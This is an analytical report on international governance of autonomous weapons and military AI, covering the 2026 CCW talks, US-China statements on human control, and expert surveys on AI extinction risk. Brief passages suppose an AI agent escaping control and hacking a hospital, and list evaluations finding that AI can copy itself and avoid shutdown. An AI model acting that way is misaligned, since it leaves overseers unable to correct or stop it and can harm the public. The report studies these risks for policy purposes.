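Russia expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the weapons had "big advantages" and could make it easier to comply with the laws of war, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. So governments disagree about whether a ban would save civilians or endanger them, much as they disagree about the effects of banning solar geoengineering.

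Accuracy alone would not settle the question, because an army with more accurate weapons may also use them more often. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that each kill one civilian on average. If it switches to an autonomous system that kills 0.6 civilians per strike, but carries out 300 strikes because they are cheap and put none of its soldiers at risk, it will kill 180 civilians instead of 100. Critics quoted in The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* similarly argued that governments may start wars more readily if their own soldiers are safe. Military planners like the weapons partly because they keep soldiers safe.

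Other forecasts concern who will get the weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Alabama Public Radio that criminals and individuals can already buy or build some of them. Human rights groups fear that a repressive government could program a swarm of drones to attack everyone carrying a poster. Someone who believes the American army would use autonomous weapons carefully can still want a ban because of who would get them next.

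### Forbidding some systems and regulating others

Most proposals now would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under its approach, a navy could keep a gun that shoots down missiles, perhaps with limits on where and for how long it operates by itself, but an army could not send out a drone to search a town for people to kill, however accurate it was.

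Governments can accept this two-part structure and still disagree widely about which weapons to prohibit. According to Yeni Şafak, the Swiss president of the November conference said the next stage would clarify which weapons "can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" and which can only be regulated. That law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so prohibiting only the weapons that cannot comply with it would mostly restate it. The ICRC's prohibition on targeting people would go further, because it would also cover weapons that comply.

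The definition creates a similar problem. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. An army that loads a list of vehicle types into a drone might claim that its officers identified the target and that the drone therefore falls outside the rules.

### From informal meetings to agreed elements

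The parties held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019, the parties had agreed on principles, including that existing law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, a majority of the parties wanted to negotiate new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations. The parties instead gave the group of experts ten more days of meetings in 2022, and have since made several small changes to its task.

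| Year of decision | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures |
| 2022 | "intensify" that work and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, with a report due in 2028 |

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. In December 2023, it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it adopted another by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both, and India voted against the first. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiations on an instrument.

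Those totals overstate how many governments were ready to negotiate. In August 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, including 66 parties to the CCW, barely half of its membership. Some of the gap exists because many UN members have not joined the CCW, but voting for a non-binding resolution also commits a government to very little.

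The experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft by their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. On 4 September 2026, they adopted a set of elements by consensus. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that these include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and rules on responsibility.

The chair described human control as a way to ensure that users comply with the law. A government that thinks machines should never decide to kill can support the requirement for that moral reason, while Russia can accept it as a means of obeying existing rules. As with other incompletely theorized agreements, problems arise when the two reasons lead to different conclusions, for example if a machine would comply with the law better without a human in charge.

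Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The experts therefore reached consensus partly by dropping one of the clearest rules.

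### The decision of November 2026

Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed at the Seventh Review Conference to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The United States wanted five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued the talks informally to get around the veto.

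The parties reached a compromise at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. They will "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, but the expert group may recommend one when it reports in 2028.

Press accounts of the result differ sharply. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian's report, says that the talks collapsed. A News led with the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement". The first account compares the result with the binding treaty that most states wanted and that the UN Secretary-General had hoped would be finished in 2026, while the second compares it with the group's earlier tasks. Nakamitsu allowed for both readings when she spoke of a "glass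 half full or half empty", as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

The wording supports a modest version of the second view. In 2021 the parties agreed to "elaborate" only "possible measures", and now they have agreed to elaborate an instrument. The timing is also closer to the one year that the seven states wanted than to the five that the United States wanted. But the parties took five years to get this far, and they have postponed their main disagreement, which was over legal force.

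### What the main governments want

Russia has taken the firmest position. In September its delegate said he saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. He called human control important but said each state should choose its own form of it.

The United States has long preferred voluntary rules. In 2021 it proposed a code of conduct, which its delegation said would help clarify what international law requires, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The United States told the 2026 conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, but it still resisted a binding treaty. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats at the talks accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could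 accept.

China told the preparatory meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wants a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In November, it was among the states that expressed support for, or at least openness to, a new protocol. In 2021, however, Human Rights Watch listed it as favouring a ban on use only, which would let it continue to develop and stockpile the weapons. India, one of the four states that Human Rights Watch blamed for the 2021 deadlock, has long treated the CCW as the proper forum.

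European governments are divided. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a protocol should separate "the acceptable and the unacceptable", and that another round of discussion without negotiation would settle nothing. Britain emphasised keeping the consensus, and two EU diplomats later named Britain among the countries that resisted binding rules. France suggested a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

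Reports conflict on whether France and Germany support binding rules. WGCU lists both among at least 50 states calling for binding rules on a strict timetable, while Antena 3 reports that they oppose a binding law. Perhaps they supported binding rules in general statements but retreated when delegates discussed the actual text.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States both argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. These duties apply even when software chooses the target, and the commander remains responsible. Supporters of this view can add that general rules still apply as technology changes, whereas a treaty written around the technology of 2026 might soon be out of date, or might forbid a system that would have spared civilians.

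But general rules leave much to interpretation. One army may think that "feasible precautions" require a person to look at each target, while another may think that testing the software beforehand is enough. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The United States implicitly concedes part of this by arguing for a code of conduct to clarify what the law requires.

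Existing law also contains no explicit rule that a human must make the decision to kill. If armies applied the current rules strictly, that might satisfy someone worried about civilian casualties, but it would not satisfy someone who morally objects to a machine making that decision.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often point out that the CCW has banned a weapon that was not yet in wide military use. In October 1995, its parties agreed on a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. At least one producer, in China, was already marketing a portable model. Governments disagreed then, too, about whether the general rule against unnecessary suffering already covered such weapons, but they still agreed to a specific ban.

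The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the protocol on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons. States tend to accept a ban when a weapon has limited military value, when they have other ways to do the same job, and when they can define it narrowly. Blinding lasers met these conditions. An army can stop an enemy soldier in many other ways, and the protocol left it free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Autonomy, by contrast, could be useful in almost any weapon and is difficult to define.

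Her argument is persuasive, and the role of forecasts strengthens it. In 1995, the parties could judge the harm of blinding lasers directly, without having to predict it. They also gave up so little by banning them that even a small probability of harm would have justified the ban. With autonomous weapons, the parties disagree about the effects and expect to give up something valuable.

The closest equivalent today might be a ban on systems whose behaviour their own users cannot predict or stop. Commanders have little use for such weapons, so armies would give up little by accepting the ban. They could still use most of the weapons that worry the ICRC, including accurate ones that find and attack people.

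The CCW's member states have adopted no new limits on any type of weapon since the 1990s, although a 2003 protocol deals with unexploded munitions left behind after wars.

### Why the talks are stuck

Disagreement about the risks probably explains only a small part of the deadlock, although governments do disagree, and officers who work with these systems may sincerely believe that the weapons will spare civilians. In September, Russia and the United States both accepted the experts' elements on the understanding that their legal status was unsettled. A government that expected the rules to increase civilian deaths would have reason to oppose even a voluntary version. Russia and the United States seem to object more to being bound than to the text itself, at least after their own deletions.

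Parties that disagree only about accuracy also have an obvious compromise. They could permit only those systems that tests show to harm fewer civilians than soldiers would, and each side could expect the tests to prove it right. Running the tests would be difficult, since a system's results on a firing range are a poor guide to its performance in a crowded city. Armies would also have to show their targeting software to their rivals, which they are unlikely to do regardless of the results.

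Military interest explains more of the resistance. Two EU diplomats named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules, and all six have advanced arms industries. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference.

China and Ukraine fit this explanation less well, because both depend heavily on drones but were at least open to a protocol. They may have expected the regulated category to include the systems they care about. They also risk little by supporting a treaty that Russia is certain to block, so their openness is weak evidence of what they would sign.

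ABC News' *Nations renew talks on 'killer robots' as deal hopes narrow* reported in 2021 that some governments also worry that enemies or armed groups would develop the weapons even if those governments did not. Verification would be very hard, since the same drone may be able to attack with or without human approval depending on a software setting, which its owner could change after an inspection. As in the threshold model, a government that distrusts others may therefore refuse a ban even if it considers the weapons dangerous.

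The consensus rule is the immediate reason the parties did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They very likely would have agreed if a two-thirds vote had been enough. The states that wanted a treaty also softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. And the rule makes the other governments' positions hard to judge, since a country that quietly dislikes binding rules can let Russia take the blame.

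But, as with cloning, a treaty adopted by vote would not have bound the states that opposed it. One advantage of the consensus rule is that Russia and the United States have had to discuss the text line by line. Russia, which has a veto in the CCW, predictably calls it the "best possible platform" and other forums counterproductive.

Delay is itself harmful, and these talks fit the account of lock-in in *A theory of international technology regulation* well. The weapons were largely hypothetical when the talks began, but by November 2026 a Brazilian delegate was telling the conference that armies were already using them.

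### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a ban could stop waiting for consensus. Governments frustrated with the CCW went outside it to negotiate treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can agree on such treaties within 15 months. The General Assembly is one possible forum, since a large majority there has already voted for negotiations.

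How much a treaty among like-minded states would achieve depends on why a government wants the ban. A government that thinks it wrong to let a machine decide to kill can act on that belief whatever Russia does, and the treaty would commit all its members to do the same. A government worried mainly about civilian deaths needs the heaviest users of these weapons to change what they do, so a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel might remove very little of the danger.

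The landmine treaty suggests that outsiders can change their behaviour too. The United States never joined, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpiles. But the United States supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024, and a year later five European members that border Russia began to withdraw from the treaty because they feared an attack. Landmines are an old weapon with many substitutes, and most countries had given them up years before. If states abandon that ban when they feel threatened, they will probably find it harder to keep one on weapons they expect to need in the next war.

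## The United States and China on human control of nuclear and military decisions

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva argued over a treaty on autonomous weapons. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. Two years earlier, Xi and Joe Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China are military rivals and compete for the lead in AI, which raises the questions of how much they agreed on and why they could agree at all.

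### The Lima statement of 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, included in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has the same sentence with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

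The American readout then adds a sentence on military AI, which the Chinese one leaves out. But a Chinese spokesperson included the point the next day in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xinhua, the state news agency, gave a shorter version in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

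| Text | On nuclear weapons | On military AI |
|---|---|---|
| American readout (The White House) | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" |
| Chinese readout (Pekingnology) | "stressed the need to maintain human control" | Nothing |
| Chinese spokesperson (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |
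| Chinese news report (Xinhua) | "human control, instead of AI" | Nothing |

The sentence about nuclear weapons in the two official readouts does not mention AI. The connection is clear only because the sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, which may be why Xinhua added "instead of AI". The word "maintain" implies that humans already have control. Neither text defines control or includes a promise by either leader never to automate a launch. The statement is therefore close to a prohibition in content but weaker in form.

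Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, discussed the statement with reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said that the United States and China had never made such a statement before. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he was concerned about the long-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

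China had reportedly resisted the agreement for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). One reporter pointed out to Sullivan that China had recently refused to join a text, drawn up at a conference in Seoul, that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two countries did not have this agreement at their summit a year before and now did.

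### The "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, they set up broader talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean all AI, so the talks cover the systems companies sell today. They are not a negotiation about superintelligence in the usual sense of AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

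According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. But a few days later a Chinese spokesman called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported. He also said the UN should have a central role in governing AI.

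The White House announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

The two sides had already held the first round of talks by then. China's commerce ministry said it took place during trade talks in the United States that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not list any results on AI. The most likely result is the incident channel, because Bessent had focused on it in his meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

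Bessent had larger plans for the next round, due by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He had also suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

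Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report on the trip, describes mostly agreements to keep talking and mentions no results from a November round of talks.

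Neither the dialogue nor the channel prohibits anything, but the channel might reduce distrust. If a Chinese AI agent got out of control and broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington before American officials mistook the incident for a deliberate attack. But Beijing would have to admit losing control of a system, and it might prefer to wait and see whether anyone noticed.

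### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described the new understanding on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. He put it in three different ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
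- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an offensive and an AI system then chooses and attacks every target without further approval. The first version would forbid this. Under the second, the answer depends on whether "action" means the whole offensive or each strike. The last version would allow it because a human launched the operation. A single drone attack on a truck without human approval would probably break only the first version.

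Nobody has said publicly what "major" means. A fleet's automatic defence against a hundred incoming missiles could count as a major action or a routine precaution. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, since an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is still involved.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it covers all AI, but it does not mention military action. It also describes what Xi urged, while Bessent described what both leaders had agreed. The American delegation in Geneva said only that the leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons.

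The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Neither government announced a way to verify it. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but the evidence for a shared rule is weaker than in Lima, where both governments published almost the same sentence.

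Trump announced on the day of Bessent's interview that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. The two leaders' public remarks suggest that they are not equally worried about AI, but this did not prevent them from agreeing on human control.

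### Why rivals could agree

A leader can want to keep command of his weapons without thinking AI is dangerous. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces. Both would have reason not to share that power with a machine, even one that never made a mistake.

This motive probably made the Lima statement easier to agree on, but it does not explain why China reportedly resisted the statement for months. Perhaps Beijing did not object to the rule but disliked discussing its nuclear forces with Washington. Leaders may also have reason to automate retaliation, because an enemy might hope to escape it by killing them first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate in that case, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to take the final step. The motive is weaker still in conventional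 war, where leaders routinely leave decisions to their officers.

If neither country plans to let AI launch nuclear weapons, both also give up almost nothing by promising not to. In the threshold model, leaders with very different estimates of the danger can all accept a rule that restricts them so little, provided it removes at least some risk.

An agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches also requires little trust. If China let software launch its missiles, the United States would have no obvious reason to do the same, since that would only create a second way for an error to start a nuclear war. Each country can keep humans in control for its own safety, much as a government can ban reproductive cloning at home whatever its neighbours do.

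Conventional war is different, because a side that waits for human approval may be slower. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries can. If one army's officers need ten minutes to approve a list of targets and the other army's software needs a second, the first may lose its aircraft before they take off. An army that obeyed a strict rule on military AI would therefore be at a disadvantage if the other army did not, so each side would want proof that the other was obeying it. For now, both armies can avoid this problem by assuming that the word "major" leaves their own plans allowed.

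The wording of the Lima statement also helped. It refers to an act, the use of nuclear weapons, so the negotiators did not have to define AI or decide how capable a system must be before it is dangerous. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, and the term will not go out of date when companies release new models. In Geneva, by contrast, governments have spent years working on a definition of autonomous weapons.

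But the statement doesn't cover what happens before the decision. Suppose an AI system calculates a 95% chance that enemy missiles are on their way, and a president has ten minutes to respond. He controls the decision, but nearly everything he knows about the attack comes from the system. A rule about AI in early-warning systems might prevent more accidents. To agree on one, the two governments would have to discuss which software may analyse their radar data, a subject both would consider secret.

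States can name an act to prohibit and still fail to agree on a treaty, as happened with reproductive cloning. Bessent's phrase "major military actions" also names acts, but they are much harder to recognise than a nuclear launch.

Finally, neither understanding is legally binding. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva while Bessent presented a verbal agreement on much the same subject as a major achievement. Washington seems to have found the principle acceptable as long as it created no legal duty, though the comparison is imperfect because the Geneva text was also more detailed and involved many more countries. The lack of a legal duty also cannot fully explain why the two countries agreed, because China refused to join the Seoul text, which was not binding either.

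Whether the two governments can agree on a rule probably depends most on how much each would have to give up. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department placed new limits on remote access to advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead. He had a point, since both countries can keep the agreement and still build whatever AI they like. The two governments are much further from agreement on limits to chips or AI development, which do affect the competition.

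These cases suggest that states will most easily agree on rules that concern recognisable acts and require them to give up little. They do not need to agree on how large the risk is, and may not even need to trust each other. But states often give up little because none of them intended to do what the rule forbids, and in that case the rule will not prevent much harm, at least in the near future.

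### Whether such statements change anything

A sceptic would say that both governments are doing what they would have done anyway. Sullivan himself saw no imminent danger that the Lima statement needed to avert, and he told a reporter that he had no assurances Trump would honour it. Verification would be extremely difficult, because an inspector who learned how a country's nuclear command system works would also learn how to attack it.

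Liao supports the principle of human control, but he doubts it will hold in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. He argues that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and without these it is hard to know which decisions to reserve for humans.

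Sullivan replied that countries have to "start somewhere" with basic principles and build on them. Once a government has published a principle, others can hold the government to it. An American senator could ask whether a new warning system leaves the president enough time to exercise control. Washington and Beijing could also ask other nuclear powers to make the same statement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed that week to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, and those talks would give the United States and China an opportunity to ask Russia.

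The record so far gives this reply some support. Two years after Lima, an administration that had not promised to uphold the Lima statement claimed a wider agreement with the same Chinese leader. However, Bessent's reported remarks do not mention Lima, so the statement may not have contributed to the later understanding. Earlier cases are mixed. The Vienna Convention set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but a treaty limiting them followed within three years. The principles on autonomous weapons that governments agreed on in Geneva by 2019 have still not led to a binding treaty.

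The two governments could answer some of the doubts without allowing inspections or revealing any software. They could publish the Shenzhen agreement in identical words and give examples of a "major" action, such as a missile strike on another country's territory. Each could also say which officer must approve such an action. If they will not even put the agreement in writing, the sceptics are probably right about it.

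## How far experts disagree about extinction from AI

Governments would give up far more by limiting AI development than by promising to keep humans in control of weapons, so disagreement about the danger is more likely to prevent an agreement. In 2023, researchers asked 22 people who had studied the question for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their answers ranged from 0.0000001% to 65%.

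A government might reasonably wait for experts to settle this dispute if more discussion or a few more years of evidence would lead them to agree. Several studies help show whether that is likely.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed a survey to researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest survey of its kind. One question asked researchers to divide 100% probability among five possible effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median researcher gave about 5% to the worst category, about the same as in the group's 2022 survey.

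The result shows that concern extends well beyond campaigners, but it does not strictly estimate the chance of extinction. The category includes extinction only as an example, so a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible could still assign the category 20% because they fear a permanent worldwide dictatorship. AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly, and in 2023 it gave some respondents a version of that question limited to the next 100 years.

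The low response rate is another reason for caution, since researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) defends the group's method by comparing it with a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4%. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show what the 85% of researchers who didn't respond to AI Impacts' survey think. Respondents also don't have to defend their answers to anyone who disagrees.

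### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They made individual forecasts, then revised them in teams and wrote down their reasons.

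The institute offered prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it asked participants to predict what the other forecasters would say and rewarded those who came closest. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
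|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce a shared estimate. But the institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

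The two groups disagreed about more than when powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

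There are reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the answer format probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already thought about their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

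The institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. Despite their disagreement about the risk from AI, both gave it the largest share of these small amounts.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Some readers suspected that the tournament had not given participants enough time to understand each other. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, with eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended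 the worried participants. These were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

The institute paid the participants by the hour for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The sceptics read introductions to the case for concern and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair tried to summarise each other's views and find events that would change their minds.

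At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. That reaction therefore probably accounts for much of this small convergence.

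Misunderstanding does not convincingly explain the remaining gap between the two sides. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments closely matched what the other side had written. Participants can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, but after eight weeks, lack of contact is an unlikely explanation.

The groups also agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people miserable, and the worried group saw 40%.

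The two groups differed far more about speed. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about what happens in the decades after AI overtakes us at most work. The groups still disagreed when the institute defined the disaster differently, as AI killing 60% of humanity before 2100. The worried group's median probability was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

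### Events that would change their minds

The participants and organisers listed about 250 possible developments, most of which would either happen or not by 2030, and tested the most promising. Each person estimated how likely each development was and how great they would consider the danger if it happened. The table gives each group's median estimates for five of these developments.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event, worried | Chance of the event, sceptics | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens, worried | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
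|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

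The two groups mostly looked for different evidence. The worried participants paid most attention to whether researchers were solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous. Faster economic growth, a common subject in public debate about AI, would not have changed the median estimate in either group.

Each group also gave a lot of weight to people like its own members, as the second and third rows show. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new information. If so, each member may wait for others in the group to change their minds first.

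The event in the first row was one of the best candidates for bringing the sides together, but learning whether it had happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Part of the reason is that someone with a very low estimate must consider a large increase unlikely. If you put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% today, you cannot think there is more than a 10% chance that you will later put it at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already averages out to 0.1%.

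Evidence can widen the gap between people who interpret it in the same way. Suppose both sides see evidence that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The sceptics' 0.12% becomes 0.24% and the worried group's 20% becomes 33%, so the gap grows from about 20 points to about 33. To bring the median sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be roughly 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

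### Why some estimates are high and others low

The sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time. Someone must build a superintelligent system, its goals must be incompatible with human survival, people must fail to stop it, and it must reach everyone, even those in very remote places. A worried participant replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

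Differences at each step can multiply into a much larger difference at the end. Suppose extinction takes five steps. Someone who gives each step a 25% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, while someone who gives each a 72% chance would put it at 19%. These figures are close to the two groups' medians. The example shows how people's estimates could differ by a factor of about 200 without wildly different views on any one step, though the participants did not calculate their estimates this way.

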